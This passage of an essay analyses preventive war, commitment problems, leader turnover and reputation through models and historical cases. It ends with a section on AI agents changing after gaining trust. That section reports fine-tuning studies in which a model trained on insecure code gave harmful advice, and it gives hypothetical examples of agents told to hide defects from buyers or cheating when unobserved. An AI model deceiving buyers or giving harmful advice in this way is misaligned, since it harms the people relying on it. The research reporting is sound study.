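where Δ is the rise in one side's probability of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the shift must be above 25 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

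Powell found the same mechanism in two other kinds of war. When striking first brings a big advantage, a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike, which shifts power towards the opponent. Power can also shift when states bargain over a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon had shown that a state may give up such territory piece by piece without fighting if each piece changes the military balance only slightly. But if the next piece contains a mountain pass that would greatly improve the other side's chances of winning a war, the state may fight to keep it.

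In Powell's main model, each state's goals stay the same throughout. The rising state demands more later only because it can get more. Preventive war can therefore make sense even when everyone knows exactly what the rival will want in twenty years.

### What a change of motive adds

A two-period example with invented numbers shows how a possible change of motive combines with a change of power. In each period, a declining state and its rival divide a prize worth 1. The declining state proposes a split, and the rival accepts it or fights. A single war settles who gets the prize in both periods. The declining state would win with probability 0.9 now but 0.2 later. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1. It reduces the rival's payoff by 0.6 if the rival is benign, meaning very reluctant to fight, and by 0.05 if the rival is hostile. The rival is benign now and turns hostile before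 the second period with probability α, and the declining state can see whether it has changed.

If the declining state fights now, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning prizes worth 2 and loses 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 1.7.

To find the value of peace, start with the second period. A benign rival would then expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from fighting, so it accepts 0.2 and leaves the declining state 0.8. A hostile rival would expect 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the declining state keeps only 0.25. In the first period the rival is both benign and weak, so it would lose by fighting and accepts nothing. The declining state keeps the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth

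1 + 0.8(1 − α) + 0.25α = 1.8 − 0.55α

The declining state does better by fighting if this is below 1.7, which happens when α is above about 0.18.

If α is zero, peace is worth 1.8 and the declining state accepts its decline. If instead its odds of winning stay at 0.9, even a rival that is certain to turn hostile can demand only 0.05 in the second period. Peace is then worth at least 1.95, so no value of α leads to war. Whatever the other numbers, as long as the odds stay the same, the declining state can always find an offer that both states prefer to war.

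This supports Copeland's view that decline and the chance of a change in motives are dangerous together. The more the state expects to decline, the smaller the chance of hostility that is needed to make war worthwhile:

| Declining state's later chance of winning | It fights now if α is above |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | never |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0% |

If the state's later chance of winning is below 0.1, it should attack even a rival that is certain to stay benign. Decline alone can therefore cause war, but in this model a change of motive can do so only if the state is also declining.

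In Powell's theory, motives and military strength have similar effects because both change how much a rival can lock in later, which depends on its odds of winning and on how much it minds fighting. In the example, a rival that turns hostile can suddenly demand 0.75 instead of 0.2, though it has no more soldiers than before. A benign rival that was certain to win would expect only 0.4 from a war, because it would still hate fighting. The condition in Powell's 2006 article treats shifts in power as certain, but he notes that a more general version, in Powell (2004), allows for random ones. A possible change of motive is a random shift of this kind.

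The case for war rests on several assumptions, the most important being that victory settles the future. If war settled only the present period, the declining state would never fight, because it would get 0.8 from war instead of 1 from peace and would face the same second period either way. The rival must also be unable to bind its successors. If its government could guarantee that every later one would accept 0.2, peace would be worth 1.8 to the declining state, however the rival's motives changed.

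The less the declining state values the future, the higher α must be to justify war. If it values the second period 20 per cent less than the first, α must be above 27 per cent, and if it values the second period half as much, above 55 per cent. Leaders with the short horizons that Edelstein describes would seldom find preventive war attractive. Raising the declining state's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the threshold to 36 per cent, and governments have often underestimated what a war would cost them.

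War becomes more attractive if we assume that the declining state can't tell whether its rival has changed. Its best policy in the second period is then usually to offer 0.2 and risk a war with a hostile rival. Peace is worth 1.8 − 0.7α under this policy, and the threshold falls from 18 to 14 per cent.

### Shifts that others can see coming, and slow ones

In the example, the rival grows stronger whoever governs it. But according to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the most dangerous shifts in power, the large and rapid ones, almost always come from a decision to build new weapons, above all nuclear ones. Japan's and West Germany's economies grew quickly in the 1980s, but neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never considered them threats.

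New weapons also take years to build. If a stronger state can see a weapons programme from the start, it can strike before the programme is finished, and a rival that expects a strike won't begin the programme. Debs and Monteiro conclude that this sort of preventive war requires uncertainty about whether a build-up is happening. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which they attribute to the Bush administration's inability to be sure that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

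States have much less reason to fight a peaceful rival now if a hostile successor would still have to spend ten years arming in plain view. Nobody can deter an election or a leader's change of heart, but neighbours could wait for the new government to start arming and threaten it then. The argument for war now is stronger if the rival can arm in secret, or if it is already building the weapons for defensive reasons and a hostile successor would inherit them.

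Kocher thought the theory should calm fears of an American preventive war against China, since the United States could see a global Chinese navy coming and deter it. China has since built a navy that can challenge America's, though perhaps not yet all over the world. The United States saw this happening but neither prevented it nor went to war. This is reassuring about preventive war, but it casts some doubt on how easily states can deter a build-up they can see.

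Slow economic growth may not be as harmless as the 1980s suggest, either. The political scientist Colin Krainin argues that gradual shifts can cause preventive war if they continue for long enough. Powell's reasoning shows how. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the benefits falls by 2 percentage points a year for 20 years, from 90 to 50 per cent. Each year's shift is far below the 25 points in Powell's condition, but the state can compare its position today with its position in 20 years. If both sides discount the future by about 1 per cent a year, fighting now is worth 72 per cent of the whole stream of benefits to the declining state, while it can get at most 67 per cent from peace. If they discount by about 5 per cent a year, it can get more than 80 per cent from peace and has no reason to fight.

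### When the successor may be worse, or better

A possible change of leader can affect bargaining now even if nobody expects the balance of power to shift. *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford 2012) models a leader who may lose office if she concedes too much in a crisis. Her successor may be more or less willing to fight, and can renegotiate any settlement she leaves behind. Her adversary therefore has to consider not only whether she will accept its demands but also how they will affect her chances of staying in office.

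Wolford finds that the result depends on who is likely to follow her:

- If the successor would be about as resolute as she is, her fear of losing office can lead her to demand more than the adversary will concede, which causes war.
- If the successor would be more resolute, the adversary may make concessions it could otherwise have avoided, to help her stay in office.
- If the successor would be less resolute, the adversary may attack in order to bring her down and get better bargains afterwards.

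The second result suggests how the declining state in the two-period example could avoid fighting. Suppose α is 30 per cent, so that peace is worth only 1.635 and the declining state would fight. If it could cut α to 10 per cent by giving the rival's present leader 0.03 of the first prize to show to her voters, peace would be worth 1.715, and it would do better to make this concession than to fight. This is close to Edelstein's case for engagement, except that the declining state is protecting a particular leader and does not need to change what anyone in her country wants.

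Helping a moderate leader stay in office can be hard. A concession from a foreign state may strengthen her at home, but her opponents may also cite it as evidence that the foreign state is weak or that she is its favourite. The foreign state also has to be right about who would replace her. If it mistakes a moderate opposition for a hostile one, it makes unnecessary concessions.

*Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) concludes that a foreign state may attack a dovish leader, though it knows she prefers peace, because it expects to lose a peaceful settlement when a hawk replaces her. The paper assumes that a leader's own characteristics affect how well her country would do in a war, so the hawk would have more bargaining power than the dove even if the army and economy stayed the same. It also assumes that a decisive war can protect a settlement from later renegotiation.

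In this model, attacking can make sense even if the rival's economy isn't growing and it has no new weapons, because a change of leader itself changes the rival's power. A strict reading of Copeland, which separates decline from changing motives, would miss this possibility. But the argument holds only if leaders greatly affect how well their countries fight and victory restrains the loser's later governments for a long time. Both can be true, but Germany's recovery between 1918 and 1939 shows that a victor can badly misjudge how long that restraint will last.

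Leaders may also start wars to avoid being replaced themselves. In one of Powell's models, a ruling faction divides the country's wealth with its domestic opponents and cannot trust them to be generous if they take power. Suppose whoever governs keeps 90 per cent of the wealth. The ruling faction expects a 30 per cent chance of staying in power if it settles a foreign dispute, but a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins. If it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the wealth, it expects to get about 46 per cent of the original wealth by fighting, but only 34 per cent by settling, even if the foreign state hands over everything in dispute. No foreign concession could therefore persuade it to settle, although the country as a whole would be much better off without the war.

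### When likely turnover favours peace

States pay every year for the forces that deter their rivals, a cost the argument so far has left out. Powell shows that a state may prefer fighting one war to paying this cost forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the burden continued indefinitely, it could "drive us to war" or towards dictatorship.

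In *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (2020), Robert Schub argues that a state facing a high cost of peace is more willing to keep paying it if the rival will probably have a new leader soon. The new leader may be easier to live with, and if not, the state can fight later. Weapons bought to keep the peace in the meantime would still be useful in a later war, as the news outlet The World explains in its account of the article.

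Suppose that war costs a state 60 whenever it happens and permanently removes the threat. Deterring the rival costs 10 this year and a total of 70 in later years. If the rival's leader is sure to stay, the state should fight now, because waiting would cost 10 and then at least another 60. Now suppose a new leader will take over next year and is equally likely to make later deterrence cost 20 or 120. The expected cost of later deterrence is still 70. But the state can choose deterrence if it costs 20 and war if deterrence costs 120, so waiting has an expected cost of 10 + 10 + 30 = 50. The state should therefore wait, since fighting now costs 60. Even if the bad outcome were 200 instead of 120, the expected cost of waiting would still be 50, because the state would fight in that case anyway. This is why, according to PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace*, a summary of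 Schub's article, his result holds even when the expected cost of deterrence does not fall, and can hold even when it might rise.

Schub tested the theory on pairs of rival states by looking at whether one state started a war against its adversary. He used the adversary's military spending to measure how costly peace was, and its recent rate of leadership turnover to measure how likely another change was. He found that when the adversary's military spending was high, the yearly chance of war was about 2 percentage points lower if the adversary had changed leaders twice in the previous ten years than if it had not changed leaders. When spending was low, turnover had no measurable effect.

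Two percentage points a year is a large difference. Cutting the yearly risk from 3 to 1 per cent, for example, would lower the chance of at least one war in ten years from about 26 to 10 per cent. The effect appears only where peace is expensive, which is also good evidence for the theory, because if changeable countries were simply more peaceful in general, the effect would probably show up at low spending too.

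But the number of past changes of leader is only a rough guide to what a rival government expected at the time. The number may be the same for a president in her last year in office and one who has just won a second term. Turnover is also more frequent in democracies, which may have other reasons for avoiding war with each other. Finally, the test counts changes of leader, and many new leaders want much the same things as the old ones. It therefore supports the claim that states wait for new leaders more strongly than the claim that new leaders usually bring new motives.

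### Punishing the leader and sparing the country

Turnover can also help states recover from broken promises. McGillivray and Smith, in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which states choose how far to cooperate and see each other's behaviour imperfectly. When foreign states catch a leader cheating, they refuse to cooperate for as long as she stays in office, but they are willing to start again with her successor.

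Citizens then have a reason to remove her. Suppose they lose 4 for each year without cooperation, they would lose 10 by removing her, and she would otherwise stay for five more years. They would lose 20 by keeping her, so they remove her. If foreign states punished the whole country forever, citizens would gain nothing by removing her. A leader who knows her citizens may remove her for cheating is more careful about keeping promises, provided she wants to stay in office and they can remove her without losing too much. If removing a dictator would take a civil war in which his people lose 100, they will put up with the lost cooperation, and he has less to fear from cheating.

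The mechanism is weaker when a leader is about to leave anyway. It also depends on other states accepting a new leader as a fresh start, which they may be slow to do. *Same as the Old Boss*, by Wu, Licht and Wolford, describes a "turnover trap" that arises when rivals are unsure how resolute a new leader is and expect to deal with her for some time. In a sample of strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007, they find that the risk of disputes escalating falls over a leader's time in office only for democratic leaders with no links to their predecessors' supporters and for autocrats who inherit their predecessors' supporters. A democratic leader without those links looks like the best candidate for a fresh start, but she is also the leader other states know least about.

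Even a successful fresh start may not last beyond the next change of leader. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that a new leader with different preferences may adopt friendlier policies, but that only a change in a rival's governing institutions should end a rivalry.

### Why the models disagree

These models have different implications for whether to fight now, partly because they start with different incumbents. As in the switching model, a change is more likely to make things worse if the rival is friendly today and better if it is hostile. Wolford's 2018 model and the two-period example start with a peaceful rival, so a possible change gives others a reason to attack. Schub's theory applies mainly to rivals that are already hard to deter, so others have more reason to hope that a change will improve things.

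They also differ on whether a state can safely wait. In Schub's theory, the state can pay for peace this year and still fight next year if the new leader is no better. In the two-period example, waiting removes most of this option because the state's chance of winning falls from 90 to 20 per cent. If the state in the deterrence example were also declining, so that a war next year would cost it 90 instead of 60, waiting for the new leader would cost 10 + 10 + 45 = 65, and it should fight now. The uncertainty about the next leader that favoured peace when power was steady would no longer be enough to prevent war.

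Disagreement also comes from different assumptions about what war achieves. In Wolford's 2012 article, successors can renegotiate the settlements they inherit, so the adversary has a reason to care who stays in office. In his 2018 article, a decisive war can prevent renegotiation, so attacking a moderate leader can be better than helping her. A government that doubts it can win decisively, or expects a defeated country to recover within a generation, has less reason to attack and more reason to offer a moderate leader something she can show her voters.

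McGillivray and Smith can be the most hopeful about changes of leader because a state in their model can survive being cheated. A state that loses a year's trade to a dishonest leader can still deal with her successor.

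## How often states' intentions change, and whether rivals act on the possibility

The models of preventive war show what a government should do if it knows how likely its rival is to change, but not how likely change is or whether governments have worried about it. Theorists on both sides look for those answers in history, often in the same few episodes.

Behaviour alone rarely settles these disputes. Jervis points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, so scholars have to consult the archives to learn what leaders feared. He did not expect the archives to end the argument, since historians still disagree about whether the First World War grew out of a security dilemma.

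If a government fears that a rival's intentions will change, its records should show officials accepting that the rival is friendly for now but worrying about an ageing king, a rising party or the next election. Officials who doubt the rival's present aims would instead argue about whether its assurances are honest, and those who fear its growing power would write mostly about its troops and railways.

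### Germany from 1871 to 1914

Germany became the strongest power in continental Europe when it united in 1871. Edelstein argues that the other powers mostly cooperated with it while Bismarck was chancellor, because they had more urgent worries and Germany's long-term aims were unclear. Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, covers five relationships in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia from 1871 to 1890. He argues that in all five, the two sides were in fact acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security.

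Rosato and Edelstein can both cite Bismarck's treaties as evidence. In 1879 he allied with Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack, but in 1881 and 1887 he also signed agreements with Russia, each for only three years. Late in 1887 his generals urged him to attack Russia before it grew stronger, and he refused. Two states that needed these precautions hardly trusted each other, but they were far from all-out rivals. The scholars differ partly because Rosato asks whether Germany and Russia took precautions against each other, while Edelstein asks why other powers did not try harder to restrain Germany.

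Bismarck worried partly that Russia's intentions would change later. He generally believed that the tsars wanted peace, but feared that nationalists who wanted Russia to lead the Slavs would push them into war. The first big change, however, came in Berlin, where Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in March 1890. The new chancellor let the treaty with Russia lapse that June, mainly because his government thought it was hard to reconcile with Germany's promises to Austria. The Russians had wanted to renew it, and by early 1894 they had allied with France. The change of leader had undone years of reassurance, although the new government had no plan to attack Russia and was not noticeably more aggressive towards it than Bismarck's had been.

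Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, stated the worry that a rival's intentions may change unusually clearly in a memorandum of January 1907. He thought Germany might be aiming at domination, or might be drifting without a clear plan. He argued that Britain did not need to decide which, because a drifting Germany could adopt the more dangerous plan at any stage, and would be just as great a threat if it became dominant without meaning to. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, replied that Crowe had been unfair to Germany's record. Sanderson may have been right, but Crowe's argument about what Germany might do later did not depend on that record.

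Copeland argues that German leaders wanted a major war in the summer of 1914 because they expected Russia to overtake them. There is good evidence that they expected this. A few weeks before the July crisis, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Jagow wrote in a letter of 18 July that Russia wanted peace for a few more years, until its army, railways and Baltic fleet were ready, and would then crush Germany with its numbers.

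Jagow described Russia as already hostile and waiting for the right time to act, not as a peaceful state that might later acquire new aims. His letter supports Copeland's view that decline frightened German leaders, but it does little to show that they feared Russia's intentions might change. Copeland could reply that people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, but if so, the archives cannot confirm that German leaders had this fear. Historians still dispute whether Berlin wanted a general war or only accepted the risk of one.

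### Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906

Between 1895 and 1906, Britain gave way to the United States on most of their disputes. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border, let the Americans build and control a Central American canal alone, and withdrew its last garrisons from Canada. Owen thinks the two countries' shared liberalism helped keep the peace. Rosato thinks they remained uncertain about each other, and that Britain stopped competing because it lacked the resources. As Irfan summarises the argument, Britain had adversaries in several parts of the world, and the distant United States was the rival it could most safely stop competing with.

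Private letters support Rosato. Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty, wrote in 1901 that he would never quarrel with the United States if he could avoid it, because the Americans could afford a larger navy than Britain's and might well build one. The next year the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told him that nothing could now restore equality between the two countries. Salisbury regretted that Britain had not fought a preventive war by intervening in the American Civil War, which he thought had been its only chance to reduce American power to a manageable size.

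There is also some evidence of goodwill. Balfour, who later succeeded Salisbury, told an audience in 1896 that war with the United States would have something of the horror of a civil war. He had reason to say this in public whether or not he believed it, so the private letters are probably better evidence. But a lack of resources cannot explain everything, because Britain found the money to outbuild the German navy a few years later. Distance explains some of the difference in how Britain treated the two countries. A hostile United States could have taken Canada, while a hostile Germany with a large enough fleet could have cut off Britain's food.

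To show that Britain trusted American intentions, a historian would need papers in which officials turned down cheap precautions because they thought no American government would attack. To show that Britain feared those intentions might change, the historian would need papers in which officials accepted that President Theodore Roosevelt meant well but worried about his successors. Selborne and Salisbury wrote neither kind of paper. They disliked what they expected to happen and concluded that Britain could no longer do much about it.

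### Germany from 1919 to 1939

France started planning for a hostile Germany as soon as the First World War ended. Marshal Ferdinand Foch argued in 1919 that France needed a military frontier on the Rhine even if Germany was a republic. The Treaty of Versailles gave France less, but it limited the German army to 100,000 men and let the Allies occupy the Rhineland for up to fifteen years. Britain and the United States also promised to help France against a German attack. President Woodrow Wilson could not bind his country without the Senate, however, and the promise lapsed when the Senate refused to approve the peace settlement. France therefore lost part of its protection against a change in Germany's intentions.

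British governments were more relaxed. From 1919 they told the armed services to assume that the empire would not fight a major war for ten years, and in 1928 they made the ten years restart every day. This rule makes some sense if a new threat takes ten years to become dangerous and the government notices it immediately. Britain abandoned the rule in March 1932, after Japan attacked China, and was at war with Germany seven and a half years later.

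Whether Germany changed type in 1933 depends partly on how one describes the Weimar Republic. Gustav Stresemann, its foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, accepted Germany's western borders and took the country into the League of Nations. But in a private letter of 1925 he listed longer-term aims that included recovering land from Poland and perhaps a union with Austria. Hitler wanted these things too, but he also wanted much more and would risk much more to get it. Jervis writes that states like Nazi Germany were willing to risk their own survival for a chance to remake the world according to their values. He classifies states by the dangers they will run in order to expand, and by this test Germany did change type.

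Outsiders could hardly have predicted this in 1925. Even in 1928, the Nazis won only 2.6 per cent of the vote. In September 1930, less than three months after the last occupying troops left the Rhineland, they won 18 per cent, and in July 1932 they won 37 per cent. Foreign governments had more than two years' warning that Germany might change before Hitler took power in 1933. He had also written openly in the 1920s about conquering land in the east, but outsiders could not know whether he would take power, and once he did, they had to decide whether he meant what he had written.

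*In the Eye of the Beholder*, by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), traces how British officials made this decision. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to overturn the status quo in eastern Europe. He relied on Hitler's writings and on what German officials, broadcasters and teachers were saying. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, stopped trusting German promises after Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, met Hitler in September 1938 and afterwards wrote to his sister that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". He changed his mind only when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia the following March.

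These officials were mostly arguing about Germany's present aims. The military chiefs of staff came closer to considering a future change when they judged that the timing of a war would depend partly on the balance between Nazi moderates and extremists. Clear evidence that Britain feared such a change would be a document in which an official accepted Chamberlain's view of Hitler but warned that the extremists might replace him or win him over.

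### The end of the Cold War

Some American officials openly worried about what would follow Gorbachev. In April 1989 the new defense secretary, Dick Cheney, said on television that Gorbachev would probably fail and be replaced by someone far more hostile to the West. An official could fear this without doubting Gorbachev's sincerity. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had raised a different worry that January, suggesting that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the West. Yarhi-Milo reports that many officials in the previous administration thought Gorbachev's 1988 proposals for competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary would make the reforms irreversible. Rosato counts this case in his favour too, and argues that the Soviet Union stopped competing because it ran out of resources. Irfan objects that a state that cannot keep up with its main adversary is no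 longer a great power, so its behaviour reveals little about rivalry between great powers.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Yarhi-Milo also studied American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. Across all three cases, she used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. She wanted to know whether observers judge an adversary's intentions mainly by its military strength or by actions that involve sacrifice, such as ending a foreign war. The evidence best fitted her own theory, that observers pay attention selectively. In this theory, leaders notice vivid information and whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually weapons.

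Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and came to call him a friend. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, also gave weight to costly actions, especially the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. But Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the withdrawal nor the treaty on intermediate-range missiles meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". Observers also disagreed about hostile actions. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 dramatically changed Carter's view of Moscow, but not that of his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance.

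The intelligence services relied mostly on counts of weapons. American analysts treated Gorbachev's foreign policy as tactical until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds. Five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they still warned in a new estimate that the Soviet Union and its allies might attack Western Europe without provocation. The British chiefs of staff made the opposite mistake in April 1938, when they calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

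Neither method works well for predicting a change of type. A personal impression of a leader goes out of date when he leaves office. Counting tanks helps a government judge how much damage a hostile successor could do, but not whether the successor is likely to be hostile. American intelligence did sometimes think about successors. In a 1978 estimate, analysts warned that the leaders who followed Leonid Brezhnev might use force more boldly if they were less impressed than he was by American military power. But they were mainly asking how new leaders would see the military balance.

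Yarhi-Milo's findings only partly support Rosato. Reagan and Shultz became fairly confident about Gorbachev's aims, which Rosato says great powers can rarely do. But they relied partly on personal impressions, as Chamberlain had when he misjudged Hitler. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right. All her cases involve Western democracies judging undemocratic adversaries, because the records of undemocratic governments are too thin. The British case is also an imperfect test of which evidence intelligence services prefer, since political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job.

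### Whether a reputation outlasts a leader

If personal impressions go out of date when a leader leaves, it matters how much of a country's reputation belongs to the country itself. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) tested this in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* with two survey experiments on reputation for resolve, meaning how likely others think a state is to stand firm in a dispute.

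In the first experiment, 1,804 Americans whom they recruited online read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Renshon and colleagues randomly varied four details:

- whether Country A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises;
- whether its present leader or a previous one had been in charge then;
- whether its leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little;
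- whether it was stronger than Country B, weaker or about equal.

On average, participants put Country A's chance of standing firm this time at 80 per cent if it had stood firm before and 35 per cent if it had backed down.

When the leader controlled foreign policy, a record of standing firm raised the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one had taken over, so a little over half of the effect remained after the change. When the leader had very little control, more of the effect remained under a new leader, about 35 points out of 51. This is roughly how a sensible observer should reason, because a leader's departure should matter more if she made the decisions.

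The second experiment used a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a real war game. A record of standing firm raised participants' estimates of Iran's resolve from 32 to 66 per cent. The part of this increase attributed to the leader was smaller than in the first experiment, at 5 percentage points for a leader with little influence and 11 for one with a lot. Participants probably already had firm views about Iran, so who led it may have mattered less to them.

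The experiments suggest that people treat a country's record as useful evidence about its next leader, but weaker evidence than it was about the last one. It is less clear that a reputation for good intentions carries over to the same degree. A country might keep its reputation for toughness through many changes of leader but lose its reputation for peacefulness after one alarming election. The participants were ordinary Americans, not ministers, and the researchers told them how much control the leader had, which foreign governments often have to guess. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to distinguish more carefully between influential and weak leaders, but they did not test this.

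Other experiments have tested how people judge a new leader's resolve. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* finds that only the state's existing reputation and its interest in the dispute consistently affect these judgements. *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions* finds that first impressions still influence later judgements. New leaders therefore seem to inherit part of their country's reputation, and their early actions seem to matter a lot. Giving early actions extra weight makes sense if the state may have just changed type, but it can mislead observers who still rely on their first impression after the leader changes her mind years later.

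Renshon and colleagues also cite studies from outside the laboratory, which find that rivals are more likely to test new leaders and that cooperation often resets when a leader leaves. A leader's personal reputation appears to have stronger effects in more authoritarian countries, where one person usually has more control.

### A rough estimate of how often friendly states turn hostile

Changes in a state's intentions are much harder to count than changes of leader, because historians can date an election or a coup to the day but often disagree about what the old and new leaders wanted.

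Counting wars gives a very rough alternative. Rosato's five relationships are a useful starting point, because optimists consider all of them examples of trust between great powers:

| Relationship | Starting year | Years until war, or until 2026 | War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 1871 | 43 | Yes |
| Britain and the United States | 1895 | 131 | No |
| France and Germany | 1919 | 20 | Yes |
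| Japan and the United States | 1919 | 22 | Yes |
| Soviet Union (later Russia) and the United States | 1985 | 41 | No |

This makes three wars in 257 years, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Without Britain and the United States, the rate doubles to 2.4 per cent. At these rates, the chance of war over twenty years is about 21 and 38 per cent respectively.

The estimate has serious problems. It is based on only five relationships, which scholars chose because they were unusually friendly. Some wars, including the one in 1914, may have had more to do with power than with new aims, and some states have turned hostile without fighting. Nuclear weapons have probably also made war between great powers less likely since 1945, whatever their governments want.

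Even so, the figures help to assess a claim that Rosato disputes in *Against Optimism*, that a great power's present intentions are a reliable guide to its future ones. If three of the five friendliest relationships that optimists can find ended in war, present goodwill doesn't guarantee future goodwill. But war in any particular year was still very unlikely.

### The United States and China in 2025 and 2026

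Rosato applied his argument to the United States and China in his 2015 brief for International Security. He observed that the Obama administration had repeatedly asked China to clarify its intentions while strengthening the American military and diplomatic position in Asia. Chinese leaders, in turn, had serious misgivings about American plans. The two countries have since become much more openly competitive, as he predicted, but this does not show that uncertainty about intentions was the cause, because theories based on China's growing power alone would predict much the same thing.

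Mearsheimer's recent work relies more on power than on intentions. In 2025 he wrote that security competition among China, Russia and the United States was "back with a vengeance" because the United States was no longer the only great power. In a talk, Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) argued that the United States has a vital interest in stopping China from dominating East Asia, because even a distant rival would be a unique threat if it dominated its own region. Their book on the subject, *The Two-Leviathan Problem*, is due in 2027, according to Mearsheimer's *Curriculum Vitae*.

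If they are right, learning more about Xi Jinping or his likely successors would not greatly change what the United States should do. A China that dominated East Asia under a peaceful leader would still dominate it when a hostile one took over. The argument resembles Crowe's about Germany, and it also leaves open how far the United States should go to prevent this outcome. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, makes the related criticism that Mearsheimer's theory limits states to what survival requires but gives policymakers little guidance on dealing with the consequences. One possible consequence is that American containment could make China's next leaders more hostile.

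The evidence on reputations suggests that a change of leader could matter more in China than in the United States. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi has more personal control than his recent predecessors had. Foreign governments therefore have reason to attach much of China's reputation to him, and to revise their views considerably when he leaves. But his successor will almost certainly come from the same party, and Renshon and colleagues note that reputations should attach more to the country when its leaders have similar backgrounds.

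Chinese officials have seen more changes of leader in Washington, but little change in its policy towards China. Donald Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and Joe Biden kept most of them and restricted sales of advanced chips to China. An observer in Beijing who counted new presidents would therefore overestimate how often American aims towards China change. Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that their rivalry is with the United States more than with any one president, and that waiting for the next election will not help much.

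Historians will probably wait decades for the internal papers that could show what each side fears. Until then, some evidence comes from precautions that take many years to put in place. Australia, an American ally, plans to receive a new class of nuclear-powered submarines in the early 2040s, and nobody can know today who will govern China then. The purchase would make equal sense for a government that trusted Xi but not his successors, one that already distrusted Xi, or one that worried only about the size of China's navy.

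## How an AI agent can change after others have come to trust it

An AI agent's principal can alter it at any time without telling anyone, and even an unaltered agent can surprise people.

Most of today's AI agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and repeatedly picks a likely next word or part of a word. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine how likely each word is. Other software supplies the model with instructions, saved notes and tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Someone can therefore change an agent's behaviour by changing its instructions, notes or tools, even if the weights stay the same.

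| What happens | Example | Does the agent's type change? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone retrains the model | A firm trains its sales agent on records of its toughest negotiators | Yes, if its aims shift along with its skills |
| Someone changes its instructions, tools or memory | The firm tells the agent to hide defects from buyers | Yes if the change gives it new aims, no if it only gives it new abilities |
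| It gets a new principal | A competitor buys the firm | In effect yes, if the new principal wants something different |
| It meets a new situation | The agent gets its first chance to cheat unseen | No, it would always have acted this way |

These answers define the agent as everything other people deal with, including its instructions and whoever controls it. If the agent were defined as its weights alone, only retraining could change its type. But that definition would be of little use to a buyer whom the agent had started to deceive because its instructions had changed.

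### Retraining and fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts and the answers it wants. For each pair, a program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the wanted answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the developer's software scores them, and a program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods change weights that the model uses for every task, so training on one task can affect its behaviour on others.

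An early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the user meant no harm and the data were ordinary and benign, though the damage was smaller in such cases. The main worry at the time was that models would stop refusing harmful requests.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). When Betley and colleagues trained a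 model on the same code presented as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Apparently, the bad intent implied by the original examples had spread to other topics.

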